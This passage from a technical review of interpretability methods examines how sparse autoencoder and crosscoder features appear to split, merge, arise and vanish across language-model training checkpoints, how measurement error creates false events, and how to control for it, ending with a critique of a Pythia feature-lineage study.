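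Such temporal splitting happened mostly to latents that fire often. Ge and colleagues suggest that the concept's firing pattern changed slightly during training, enough to justify separate latents. An invented example shows why frequency and dictionary size would both matter. A feature of strength 1 fires on 1,000 tokens at each of 20 checkpoints, but in the last ten, 100 of those tokens are replaced by others. A crosscoder latent has one code per token for all checkpoints, so a single latent cannot fit the 200 tokens on which the feature fires in only one period. The error is smallest if the latent fires at half strength on these tokens, which leaves a squared error of 0.25 per token at every checkpoint, or 1,000 in total.

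A second latent removes that error by letting each latent cover one period. A latent for another feature of the same strength would have to fire on 50 tokens at every checkpoint to remove as much error. Many such features are still missing from a small dictionary but already covered by a large one. For a feature that fires on only 100 tokens, the same 10% change would produce 100 units of error, so a second latent would remove less.

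The change in firing pattern may be a real change in the network, but the number of periods and the timing of the breaks between them depend partly on how many spare latents the crosscoder has.

### What persists across dictionary sizes

*Tree SAE* (2026) states the usual view that larger SAEs make splitting worse. If splitting continued as dictionaries grew, no size would give the right list of features. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue for a different pattern in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They suppose that a network builds its activations from a fixed list of basic, or atomic, features, and prove that, under certain conditions, larger dictionaries recover more of that list, starting with the most common features.

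They tested this on two text-embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, using SAEs of nine sizes from 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in all five larger sizes. Matching by activation correlation gave 60% for one model and 66% for the other. Latents that fired more often were more likely to persist.

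General features that split in medium-sized dictionaries sometimes returned in large ones. The table gives the share of inputs with each prefix on which one model's latent for the initial letter "a" fired:

| Latents in the SAE | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The smallest dictionary has room for only one latent for the whole family. The medium-sized dictionary has separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as". Each mixes its own direction with some of the general "a" direction, much as it would under absorption. The largest dictionary has latents for the specific prefixes and a general latent that covers them all.

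The dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues let the smaller SAEs use as many active latents per input as the largest ones. This suggests that much splitting comes from limiting active latents too tightly, which could also explain why Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in wider SAEs, if those SAEs were too sparse. But the two studies used different kinds of models, and Chanin and colleagues concluded that adjusting size and sparsity would not be enough to solve absorption. Peng and colleagues studied only fully trained embedding models, and they suggest testing the activations inside language models next.

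Keeping the limit on active latents fixed across checkpoints may itself make features appear to become more specialised. Stecher and colleagues let 32 latents fire per token throughout training. If the network represents more features per token as it learns, that limit becomes more restrictive, and specific latents could replace general ones on some tokens even though the network has kept the general features. The record would then look the same as if the network had really split them.

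### How to record splits and merges

Researchers can record splits if they allow one latent to link to several others and base the links on which tokens the latents fire on. Containment measures the share of a later latent's tokens on which the earlier latent also fired. Coverage measures the share of the earlier latent's tokens on which at least one of the linked later latents fires. In the four-way split, each part has a correlation of only 0.498 with the earlier latent but a containment of 100%, and together the parts have a coverage of 100%. For a merge, researchers run the same calculation backward in time.

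Four possible outcomes for the 100-token latent show what the extra links add:

| Tokens on which the later latents fire | One-to-one record | Record with several links |
|---|---|---|
| 60 and 40 | one survivor, one birth | split into two |
| 25, 25, 25 and 25 | one death, four births | split into four |
| 75 and 25 | one survivor, one birth | narrower latent, plus one for the lost tokens |
| all 100, and 25 of the same tokens | one survivor, one birth | unchanged latent, plus a narrower one inside it |

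One-to-one matching gives the same record for three different events. In the last of them, nothing has split at all.

High containment can also arise by chance. A latent that fires on half of all tokens will contain about half of any unrelated latent's tokens, so researchers need to compare the overlap with what they would expect from the two firing rates. Containment also doesn't show that the broader latent represents a general concept. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, treat latents and human concepts as sets of inputs, and note that one latent can cover several unrelated concepts, such as tigers and cars. Peng and colleagues found a real case: one latent in an SAE with 4,096 latents responded both to the word "transform" and to the *Transformers* films, while the largest SAE had a separate latent for each.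 Between checkpoints, the same change would look like a feature dividing, even though the later SAE had only separated two features that the earlier one had mixed.

Optimal transport gives the links numerical weights, and in principle it can represent absorption. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* works out the ideal case. If the specific latent absorbs a fifth of the general latent's energy, 80% of the general latent's energy goes to its narrower successor and 20% to the absorbing latent, which also receives all the energy of the earlier specific latent. The record therefore contains both a split and a merge, even though the network has not changed.

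Researchers need to report the shares in both directions. In an experiment with two SAEs fitted to the same small language model, 98.75% of one latent's energy went to a latent in the other SAE, but this made up only 54.76% of the second latent's energy. The shares also depend on the text. With the same SAEs, they differed significantly between stories about animals and stories about families in 91 of 120 tests.

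A claimed split should also hold across dictionary sizes. Researchers could fit SAEs with several sizes and several limits on active latents to both checkpoints, then look for a latent at the later checkpoint that still fires on all 100 original tokens. If one appears consistently at other settings, the network has probably kept the general feature. The range of sizes has to be wide because, in Peng and colleagues' example, SAEs with about 2,048 latents missed the general "a" feature that both smaller and larger SAEs recovered.

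A linear probe can't settle the question alone, because even if the network had replaced one feature with four, a probe could add up the four new directions and still detect all 100 tokens. Chanin and colleagues' test on "short" is more informative because it isolates the component that a specific latent shares with the general feature and measures that component's effect on the output. If all four latents share a component that affects the output in the same way, the network still represents something common to all four, however the SAE divides the tokens.

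### How little evidence there is of merges

Direct evidence of merges is much scarcer. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, looked for them in SAEs fitted to synthetic data with 256 known features. A merge was a latent whose direction was close to a weighted sum of two true features but not to either one alone. None appeared in 200 fits, even though, in theory, the best possible dictionary merges two features when one occurs only with the other. Splits appeared in 5 of the 20 fits that used 512 latents, and in no others. The absence of merges is weak evidence about successful SAEs, because in every setting the SAEs in this study closely matched, on average, less than 4% of the true features.

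The clearest evidence that a network itself merges representations comes from *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025). Van Rossem and Saxe trained a small recurrent network to report whether a string of zeros and ones contained an odd number of ones. Such a network reads its input one symbol at a time and keeps a running vector as its memory. They compared the vectors the network reached after different strings, without using a dictionary. During training, different strings first came to produce separate vectors, which formed a complete tree. Around the time the training error reached zero, many of these vectors merged, leaving only a limited number of distinct states. The network then worked on strings of up to 10,000 symbols, although it had trained on strings of no more than 10.

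In each of the 103,460 pairs that merged, both members had the same possible future outputs, so distinguishing them was never necessary. Van Rossem and Saxe attribute the merging to the smoothness of the network's output. If one vector already gives the right answer and a nearby one should give the same answer, moving the second towards the first reduces the error.

These merges involve whole activation vectors for particular inputs, whereas a feature is usually a direction that many inputs share. The recurrent network has no memory besides its activation vector, so once two vectors coincide, no later step can separate them. A transformer, the design behind most language models, can use earlier tokens to recover a distinction that one activation vector has lost. Two words in ordinary text also rarely have exactly the same possible continuations, so complete merges are probably less common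 in language models.

The bilingual English and Japanese latents that Inaba and colleagues found are the most suggestive case of merging in language models, but counts of latents by language can't show whether any of them came from a merge. Xu and colleagues' three patterns of change don't include merges. To establish a merge, a researcher would need to find a later latent that covers the tokens of two earlier ones, and to find this at several dictionary sizes. The later latent's direction should also affect predictions in the same way in both languages, whereas predictions in each language should have depended on a separate direction at the earlier checkpoint.

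## False births and deaths from measurement error

Suppose a researcher trains two SAEs on the same checkpoint, changing only the random seed that sets their starting weights, and then runs a tracker on them as if they came from successive checkpoints. The network hasn't changed, so every birth and death the tracker records is a measurement error. The share of latents it matches is the same-checkpoint match rate. If that rate is 70%, the tracker will falsely record 30% of the latents as dying.

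### Match rates in an unchanged network

Paulo and Belrose measured this rate with SAEs trained on the same text in the same order. Under their matching rule, which sets a threshold of 0.7 on both cosines, 42% of latents matched between two SAEs with 32,768 latents fitted to Pythia-160M. Between SAEs with 131,000 latents fitted to Llama 3 8B, 30% matched. They then fitted seven more SAEs to the same layer of Pythia-160M. About 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight.

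Many of the unmatched latents are easy to interpret, so a clear meaning is not enough to show that a birth is genuine. One of them responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a written description predicted its activity with a score of 0.865 out of 1. Its assigned partner in the other SAE had a similarity of about 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words, often in other languages.

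The match rate fell when the SAEs had more latents or allowed more of them to be active at once, and it rose with longer fitting. Very small dictionaries can be highly reproducible. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) fitted SAEs with 15 latents to sentence-level activations of a reasoning model, and 93.3% of latents matched across five seeds.

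Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated the probability that each latent in an SAE reappears in another SAE. They fitted 96 SAEs to one layer of GPT-2 and picked one as a reference. For each of its latents, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a decoder direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 to that latent's own. The average latent reappeared in about 75% of them. They call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. About 52% were stable and 10% unstable. Best match and Hungarian matching produced nearly identical sets of matched latents, with an overlap of 0.978 out of 1.

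The type of SAE had a larger effect. With an L1 penalty instead of the top-k rule, only 0.3% of latents were unstable, but the SAE explained 83% of the variation in the activations, compared with 89% for the top-k SAE.

In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs from three seeds on Pythia-70M and counted a latent as stable only if it had a match in both of the other SAEs. The share of stable latents was 64% with 64 active latents per token but only 3% with 256, partly because most latents in the latter SAEs rarely fired.

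| Study | Network | Latents in the SAE | Share matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venhoff and colleagues | Reasoning model, 7 billion weights | 15 | 93% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | about 75% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M | 8,192 | 64% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,072 | 30% |

These rates aren't directly comparable because the matching criteria differ, but they vary enough that researchers need to measure the error rate for their own SAEs instead of using one from someone else's.

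### Fits that stop too early

Tracking features requires dictionaries for many checkpoints, so researchers have a strong reason to keep each fit short. But shorter fits can produce fewer stable latents. Lim and colleagues found that, among latents that matched in both of the other SAEs or in neither, 15% were stable after 50 million tokens of fitting and 76% after 1 billion.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs fitted on fewer tokens with a reference SAE fitted on 500 million. For one type of SAE on Google's Gemma-2-2B, 2% of latents matched the reference after 5 million tokens, 17% after 25 million and 29% after 50 million. Yet reconstruction was only modestly worse than the reference's after 5 million tokens and very close to it after 25 million.

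The match rates might have been even lower with different seeds. In two of the three example pairs Ghosh and colleagues describe, the latent has the same number in both SAEs, which suggests that the short and long fits started from the same random weights.

Stecher and colleagues fitted the SAE for each checkpoint and layer in 4,000 steps with batches of 64, or 256,000 examples. If each example was the activation vector for one token, that is about a twentieth of the smallest amount Ghosh and colleagues tested. Stecher and colleagues also ran a check with longer fits and more data. They counted a latent as live only if it fired on at least 0.5% of the sample, which should also reduce the problem. With 32 active latents per token and a dictionary 64 times as wide as the layer, the average latent in a 512-dimensional layer fires on only about 0.1% of tokens, so the rule keeps only unusually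 active latents.

Fitting SAEs for longer reduces these errors but doesn't eliminate them. When Gerasimov and colleagues extended their fits to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8%. Starting each SAE from the previous checkpoint's SAE, as SAE-Track does, avoids new random starts but can make a feature appear to persist when it hasn't.

### How errors accumulate along a lineage

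A lineage survives only if every link in it succeeds. If each link in an unchanged network succeeds with probability s, a chain of n links survives with probability sⁿ. The table gives this probability for 5 links and for the 31 links needed to connect 32 checkpoints:

| Same-checkpoint match rate | 5 links | 31 links |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.04 |
| 0.70 | 0.17 | 0.00002 |

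At a match rate of 0.9 per link, which is higher than most measured rates, about 41% of lineages would end within five links even if no feature had disappeared. Adding more checkpoints makes this worse because each additional fit is another chance to lose the latent, even though the network has less time to change between fits.

The calculation assumes that every latent has the same chance of matching at every link, and that success at one link doesn't affect the next, but real latents differ too much for that. In GPT-2, an average match rate of 0.75 would leave 24% of lineages after five links. But 52% of latents are stable, each matching at least 95% of the time. If the latents they match are equally stable, they alone would preserve at least 0.52 × 0.95⁵, or 40%, of all lineages.

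Unstable latents, which appear in one fit but not in others, usually have no match at the checkpoint before or after, so the record contains a birth followed immediately by a death. An excess of features that exist at only one checkpoint is therefore a sign of measurement error, although a real feature can also be short-lived.

Frequent latents are more likely to escape this decay. In the GPT-2 experiment, stable latents fired on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%. An SAE that omits a common feature makes an error on every token where the feature occurs, so training strongly favors including it, whatever the random start. This agrees with the theory of Peng and colleagues, in which dictionaries recover the most common features first. A tracker will therefore tend to find longer lives for common features than for rare ones, even if the network keeps both equally well.

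However, frequency only weakly predicts whether an individual latent is stable. When Lim and colleagues tried to predict stability from a single SAE, frequency alone gave an AUROC of 0.61, where 0.5 is chance. Their "neighbour crowding" measure, the average cosine between a latent's decoder direction and those of its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary, gave 0.816. Crowded latents were more reproducible than isolated ones, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

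A latent in a crowded region could be matched to a neighbour of its true counterpart. However, the firing patterns of matched latents had a median correlation of 0.90, while second-best matches had a median of at most 0.03, so the matches were mostly genuine. Combining crowding with five other statistics raised the predictor's AUROC to 0.869. A tracker could use such a score to flag doubtful latents without refitting every SAE, but the predictor would need recalibrating, because its AUROC fell to 0.697 when it was trained on SAEs fitted with 50 million tokens and applied to SAEs fitted with 1 billion.

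### Different latents for the same subspace

Two SAEs can learn different latents that span the same part of activation space. Suppose three latents in one SAE point along (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and three in another point along (2, 2, −1)/3, (−1, 2, 2)/3 and (2, −1, 2)/3. Both sets span the same three-dimensional space, but the highest cosine similarity between them is 0.67, so a tracker with a matching threshold of 0.7 records three deaths and three births.

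Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence that many unstable latents behave like this. They approximated the unstable latents in one SAE using the main directions spanned by the unstable latents in another, and this worked almost as well as using the first SAE's own main directions. They also built synthetic data with 80 features pointing in unrelated directions and 20 confined to a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly from every seed, while the latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

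In GPT-2, the subspace for unstable latents had an effective dimension of about 60% of the layer's full dimension, compared with 80% for stable latents. A random subspace with 60% of the dimensions would capture about 60% of a typical vector's squared length, so a high overlap between two such subspaces is informative only when compared with that baseline.

Removing unstable latents from the reconstruction affected reconstruction quality and next-token prediction much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many to compensate for their lower firing rate. Descriptions of unstable latents more often mentioned fragments of words, such as "the substring 'Tor' at the start of words". False births and deaths are therefore likely to be concentrated among rarely firing latents for spelling and punctuation, though not confined to them.

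### Matches that do not behave alike

A tracker can also err by linking latents that do different things. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this in two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li removed one latent's contribution from a layer, removed its match from another SAE separately, and compared the resulting changes in the model's output. If these changes are δ₁ and δ₂, the error is

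ε = ‖δ₂ − δ₁‖² / ‖δ₁‖²

with both squared lengths summed over a set of images. A pair passed if ε was at most 0.25. A second change in the same direction as the first but half as large would just pass.

Across three combinations of model, layer and dictionary size, 12%, 41% and 70% of pairs passed. Li also shuffled the matches among latents in the trained SAEs, and none of the 4,608 shuffled pairs passed, so a lenient test can't explain the successes. Some pairs failed despite matching well in direction. In one layer of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 pairs with encoder and decoder cosines both above 0.7 failed.

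A simpler calculation helps explain the failures. If c is the cosine between two latents' decoder directions, ρ the cosine between their activation profiles, and r the ratio of the sizes of those profiles, then the relative difference between what they add to the layer is

1 + r² − 2rcρ

Li found that requiring this to be at most 0.25 predicted the outcome of the output test for about 99% of pairs. The requirement can be met only if cρ is at least 0.87, whatever the value of r. Two latents with a decoder cosine of 0.7 will therefore fail even if they fire on exactly the same tokens, so the usual threshold can identify latents that are related but not ones that are interchangeable.

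These errors can also accumulate. A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, so a lineage with two accepted links could connect perpendicular directions.

Li's results also limit how much the subspace explanation can account for. If another SAE had only divided the same content differently, a weighted sum of its latents should often reproduce the effect of an unmatched latent. Li fitted such sums using all the latents in the second SAE, but in each setting they passed for at most 11 of the 544 to 2,048 weakly matched pairs. Even when two SAEs' latents share a subspace, their activations may not add up to the same effect. The contrast could also reflect differences between image and language models or between the kinds of SAEs used.

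### Births and deaths made by a crosscoder

Crosscoders avoid matching errors, but the L1 penalty originally used to train them can also produce false births and deaths. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* describes two ways this happens when a crosscoder compares a base model with its chat-tuned version. The same reasoning applies to comparing an early checkpoint with a late one.

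The sparsity penalty tends to set a weak feature's decoder norm to zero, an error called complete shrinkage. The feature's contribution is then left in the reconstruction error. When checkpoints are compared, the feature's birth is recorded too late or its death too early.

Latent decoupling can affect a feature that is equally strong at both checkpoints. Suppose a feature has strength 1 and the same direction at each checkpoint. A single latent with norms of 1 and 1 adds a penalty of 2λ whenever it fires with an activation of 1. The crosscoder could instead use two latents that fire together, one with norms of 1 and 0 and the other with norms of 0 and 1. Each adds a penalty of λ, and the reconstruction is identical. The loss is the same for both solutions, but the second looks like one feature dying and another being born. A crosscoder fitted to two copies of the same checkpoint could split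 every feature this way without increasing the loss, as long as it had spare latents.

To detect these errors, the researchers developed a test called Latent Scaling. They take a latent that appears to belong only to the chat model, with activation f(x) and chat decoder direction d, and find the multiple β of its contribution that best fits the base model's activations h(x):

β = the value that minimises Σ ‖βf(x)d − h(x)‖²

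They calculate β for the chat model in the same way and divide the base value by the chat value. A ratio near 0 means the latent really is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both models. To find the cause of a false result, they repeat the calculation on the base model's reconstruction error, where a high ratio indicates shrinkage, and on its reconstruction, where a high ratio indicates decoupling.

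In Gemma-2-2B, the L1 crosscoder had 3,176 latents that looked exclusive to the chat model, but most of them failed the test. The researchers replaced the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only the largest contributions across a batch and does not penalise decoder norms directly. This removes the pressure that causes shrinkage. It also breaks the tie between one shared latent and two separate ones that allows decoupling, because one active latent uses less of the limit on active latents than two. Most of the latents that looked exclusive under BatchTopK passed the test.

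The researchers supported this result with an intervention in which they added the apparently exclusive latents' contributions to the base model's activations, then ran the rest of the chat model on the modified activations. With BatchTopK, the half of the latents that looked most exclusive reduced the difference from the chat model's predictions by 50% over the first few tokens of a response, compared with 6% for the other half. With the L1 crosscoder, the latents that looked most exclusive did no better than the rest.

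BatchTopK is biased in the other direction. It favors a latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each of two models over one that reduces it by 1.0 in only one. Over 32 checkpoints, a latent that reduces the error by 0.1 at each would reduce it by 3.2 in total, so BatchTopK would favor it over one that reduces the error by 1.0 at each of three checkpoints, or 3.0 in total. A crosscoder fitted to many checkpoints could therefore miss short-lived features. BatchTopK also can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has begun to fire on different inputs, a distinction that researchers counting births often want to make.

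The penalty that Ge and colleagues used in their pretraining crosscoder levels off for strong contributions, so it should cause less shrinkage. But if it is still summed separately for each checkpoint, one shared feature incurs the same penalty as separate copies for each checkpoint, so decoupling can still occur.

### Dictionaries fitted to untrained networks

An SAE can find latents that seem meaningful even in an untrained network. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) compared SAEs fitted to trained language models with SAEs fitted to versions with random weights. A language model described 100 latents from each SAE, and the researchers scored how well the descriptions predicted where the latents fired. The scores for trained and random networks were much closer to each other than to the scores for a control expected to perform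 at chance. Token-level features, which exist before any learning, may explain much of this result.

Gerasimov and colleagues also obtained high interpretability scores from a random GPT-2, but its latents were less reproducible than those of the trained network. Across a wide range of thresholds, SAEs fitted to the trained network kept a large group of stable latents, while in the random network the stable share collapsed. One possible reason is that an untrained network has a separate direction for each of about 50,000 tokens, so an SAE with 16,384 latents can only represent a subset of them or combine them.

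The rate of false births and deaths probably changes during training. If SAEs for early checkpoints are less reproducible than those for later ones, a tracker will record many births and deaths at first and fewer later, and the network's features will seem to become more stable. Some of that change may be real, but we can't tell how much from the event counts alone.

### Controls for an event count

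The most useful control is to refit the dictionary at the same checkpoint with different seeds, keeping the text, number of latents and fitting budget the same. The text should stay the same because changing it can change the latents. Peng and colleagues found that SAEs fitted to different collections of text shared only 26–59% of their latents. Researchers need refits at several points in training, including early ones, because the error rate may change during training.

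The share of features that survived can then be estimated by dividing the match rate between two checkpoints by the match rate between refits of the same checkpoint. If 63% of latents match between checkpoints and 70% match between refits, the estimate is 0.63/0.70, or 90%. That puts deaths at 10%, compared with 37% before the correction. This assumes that surviving features are as easy to match as the average latent. Where that is doubtful, researchers can count only latents that reappear in nearly every refit, though this tells them less about rare features. For a crosscoder, the equivalent control is to include two copies of the same checkpoint and apply Latent Scaling to any latent that seems to belong to only one.

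Refits reveal missed matches, but to estimate how many matches arise by chance, researchers can run the tracker on data with the true correspondence removed. Lim and colleagues randomly rotated one dictionary, which preserves the angles within it but breaks its relation to the other, and no pair then reached a cosine of 0.7. For a tracker based on correlation, shuffling the token order in one set of activation profiles also removes the correspondence. Li's shuffled pairs are the better comparison for claims that a feature kept its function.

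Studies also need to report event counts at several thresholds. In the SAEs that Ghosh and colleagues fitted on 5 million tokens, the encoder and decoder agreed on a partner for 67% of latents, but only 2% also met the 0.7 threshold on both cosines. Comparisons can be less sensitive to the threshold than counts are. Gerasimov and colleagues found that a stricter threshold made every type of SAE look less stable but did not change their ranking. Similarly, a claim that one period of training had more births than another is more credible if it holds at every reasonable threshold.

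When individual latents are unstable, researchers can track the subspace they span. They can take the main directions of a group of latents at one checkpoint, measure how much of the corresponding group at the next checkpoint those directions capture, and compare the result with refits and with random subspaces of the same size. If the subspace persists while its latents are replaced, the evidence supports one surviving group of features, and the births and deaths inside it should not count as events in the network.

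## A study of feature life histories in Pythia

Stecher and colleagues have made the fullest attempt so far to treat features as having lineages. They followed latents through the training of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M and concluded that each model contains about 50 early, long-lived latents that form a "scaffold" around which later ones organise. They did not report how many latents match between SAEs refitted to the same checkpoint, so it is hard to tell how much of this structure comes from the network and how much from the SAE fitting.

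### Building the lineages

They used seven checkpoints of each model, at steps 0, 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000. They studied layers 2, 5, 8 and 11 in the smaller model and layers 4, 11, 17 and 23 in the larger. They fitted a separate top-k SAE to each of these layers at every checkpoint. They then linked latents at successive checkpoints by Hungarian matching, accepting pairs whose responses to the same 20,000 tokens had a correlation of at least 0.5.

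In the final Pythia-160M model, 2,408 of the about 197,000 latents in the four dictionaries fired on at least 100 of those tokens, the threshold for counting as alive. The lineages therefore cover roughly the most active 1% of latents.

Stecher and colleagues sort changes in latents into five types of event. Assembly is the birth of a latent, and decay is its death. The other three types depend on the Containment Index, which is meant to measure how many other latents' firing patterns a latent contains. Latents with an index of at least 10 are roots, those with an index of 0 are leaves, and the rest are mids. The event is called task-general when a latent broadens into a root, abstraction when it broadens into a mid, and differentiation when it narrows into a leaf. The published formula gives a fraction between 0 and 1, but the reported values go up to 243, so the results must use a count.

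The event names come from Stecher's *From birth to loss of representations in artificial neural networks*, which adapted them from cognitive science theories of how people and animals form concepts. In that framework, assembly joins unrelated parts into a new whole, as when "fluffy" and "barks" become parts of "dog", and differentiation derives a specific concept from a general one. In the Pythia study, any live latent without an earlier match counts as assembled, whether or not it formed by joining parts.

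The study's main category is the persistent carrier, a lineage that is stable in at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0. Pythia-160M had 51 carriers and Pythia-410M had 49.

### Early births and long lives

Stecher and colleagues report that births per training step fell about 40-fold in the first 1% of training and about another 10-fold after that. They count births by token, so a new latent that fires on 500 of the sampled tokens adds 500 to the total:

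| Model | Steps 0–1,000 | Steps 1,000–10,000 | Steps 10,000–143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 1,288,000 | 154,000 | 91,000 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,414,000 | 287,000 | 82,000 |

These totals imply that the rate fell 75-fold in the smaller model and 44-fold in the larger between the first period and the second. Some of that drop comes from dividing by time. Each of these periods contains a single transition between checkpoints, but the second is nine times as long. If every transition produced the same number of false births, the rate would fall nine-fold even in a network that never changed. The totals themselves also fell, about eight-fold in the smaller model and five-fold in the larger, so a real slowdown is likely.

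The study can't show when in the first 1,000 steps the births happened, because it used none of Pythia's ten checkpoints between steps 0 and 1,000. Stecher and colleagues report a statistical test in which births precede abstractions during this period, but such a test needs a series of transitions, and their checkpoints provide only one.

Of the 51 carriers in Pythia-160M, 37 were present by step 1,000, as were 29 of the 49 in Pythia-410M. About a third were already weakly active in the untrained networks. Stecher and colleagues measured a loss above 5 nats for Pythia-160M at step 1,000 and about 2.9 at the end of training. They infer that the model settles on its scaffold long before it can predict text well. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, measured 3.73 nats for the same model at step 1,000 on text from its training corpus. By that measurement, the model had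 already learned a good deal.

The carrier rule favours early births, because a latent must appear by step 40,000, 28% of the way through training, to be present at four of the six checkpoints. As a check, Stecher and colleagues tried stricter rules. The share of Pythia-160M's carriers born by step 1,000 rose from 73% to 86% when they required five checkpoints, and to 100% when they required all six. The 100% is true by definition, since a latent present at all six checkpoints must be present at step 1,000. The 73% is more informative, because the original rule also allows carriers to first appear at step 10,000 or 40,000.

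Broad latents lasted much longer than narrow ones. Of the latents alive at step 1,000 in Pythia-160M, 43% of the broadest quarter survived to the end, compared with 0.6% of the narrowest quarter. In Pythia-410M the figures were 38% and 0.4%.

Matching errors alone could produce this difference, because trackers lose rare latents more often than common ones. If trackers matched 84% of broad latents and 36% of narrow ones at each of the five links from step 1,000 to step 143,000, only 43% of broad lineages and 0.6% of narrow ones would remain, even if the network never changed. Both match rates are within the range that other researchers have measured between SAEs fitted to the same checkpoint. Narrow latents can also be counted as dead after falling just below the threshold for being alive, for example by firing on 90 tokens instead of 110.

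The survival figures are also hard to reconcile with the number of carriers. A quarter of the 3,198 latents alive at step 1,000 is about 800, and 43% of 800 is about 340. Each of those lineages would be present at all six checkpoints and should count as a carrier, yet Stecher and colleagues count only 37. They elsewhere describe carriers as root-level, so they may also have required a carrier to contain many other latents. If they did, carriers are broad and have many latents beneath them partly because they were selected that way.

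Training SAEs on few tokens makes the matching problem worse. Stecher and colleagues used 256,000 tokens, though one of their appendices says 128,000. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used about 500 million for each SAE it compared, roughly 2,000 times the larger figure. With 256,000 tokens, the average latent in one of the Pythia-160M dictionaries would have fired only about 170 times during training.

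Stecher and colleagues addressed these concerns by repeating the analysis from three more random starts for Pythia-160M and two for Pythia-410M, and by fitting SAEs for longer on more data. The number of carriers varied by no more than 12% across random starts, and latents that were broad at birth made up at least 70% of the carriers each time. The procedure therefore reliably finds about 50 carriers, but they do not report how many of the original 51 reappeared, so the carriers may not be the same ones each time.

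It is also unclear whether the new random starts were for the SAEs or for the language models. Either is possible, because *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) released nine further training runs for each of five Pythia sizes, including the two used here. Refitting SAEs to the original model would test the measurement, while using new models would test whether training tends to produce similar carriers.

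### What removing the carriers costs

To find out whether the carriers matter to the network, Stecher and colleagues removed all of them at once from all four layers. They measured the increase in prediction loss over a baseline in which SAE reconstructions replaced the real activations. They did the same for two comparison groups of about the same size. Non-persistent roots came from the same layers and the same level of the hierarchy as the carriers but were stable at fewer than four checkpoints. The leaves were chosen to match the carriers' layers and firing rates. The table gives the increase in loss in nats, with 95% intervals:

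| Latents removed | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent carriers | 0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | 0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| Non-persistent roots | 0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | 0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| Leaves | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | 0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

In Pythia-160M, the intervals for carriers and non-persistent roots overlap widely. This doesn't rule out a difference, because an interval for the difference itself could be narrower if both groups were tested on the same text. The study doesn't report that interval. It describes the carriers' cost as about 91 times that of the leaves, but this ratio means little because the leaves' cost can't be distinguished from zero.

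The evidence is better in Pythia-410M, where removing carriers clearly did more damage than removing non-persistent roots or leaves. Stecher and colleagues found the gap between carriers and non-persistent roots in every repeat at this size. But removing leaves did more damage than removing non-persistent roots, the reverse of the order in the smaller model, so a latent's level in the hierarchy does not consistently indicate its importance.

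The researchers did not match the firing rates of carriers and non-persistent roots, so the two groups may also differ in more than persistence. In their results, removing a single latent did about the same damage per firing at every level of the hierarchy. A group could therefore do more total damage because its latents fire more often, even if they are no more important each time they fire. Comparing carriers with non-persistent roots that fire equally often and equally strongly would separate the effect of persistence from the effect of firing more.

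The baseline is another weakness. Replacing a layer with its average activation damages the model, and loss recovery is the fraction of that damage avoided by using the SAE's reconstruction instead. It is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than the average. In Pythia-410M it was 0.58 at layer 11 and 0.33 at layer 23, and in Pythia-160M it was −0.33 at layer 11. If the baseline used the reconstructions of all four layers, the smaller model was already badly damaged before the researchers removed any carriers, which might help explain its wide intervals.

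Nearly all of the increase in loss in Pythia-160M came from removing 19 carriers that a language model could label only with low confidence. They respond to inputs such as fragments of Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters, separators near HTML, and the symbol that software displays when it can't decode a character. Removing these 19 raised the loss by 0.91 nats (0.06 to 2.55), while removing the other 32, which include latents for discourse markers and word endings, raised it by 0.001 nats (−0.31 to 0.17).

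Stecher and colleagues reply that all 51 latents meet the criteria for a carrier, and that the 19 that are hard to label may be coherent detectors of byte boundaries. A second language model, which saw only each latent's strongest tokens and the words it promotes, agreed with the first about the concept for 18 of 20 carriers. This is a reasonable response to the objection that the 19 are noise. They also argue that the scaffold result holds without those 19, but it does not hold for importance, because the remaining carriers have no detectable joint effect.

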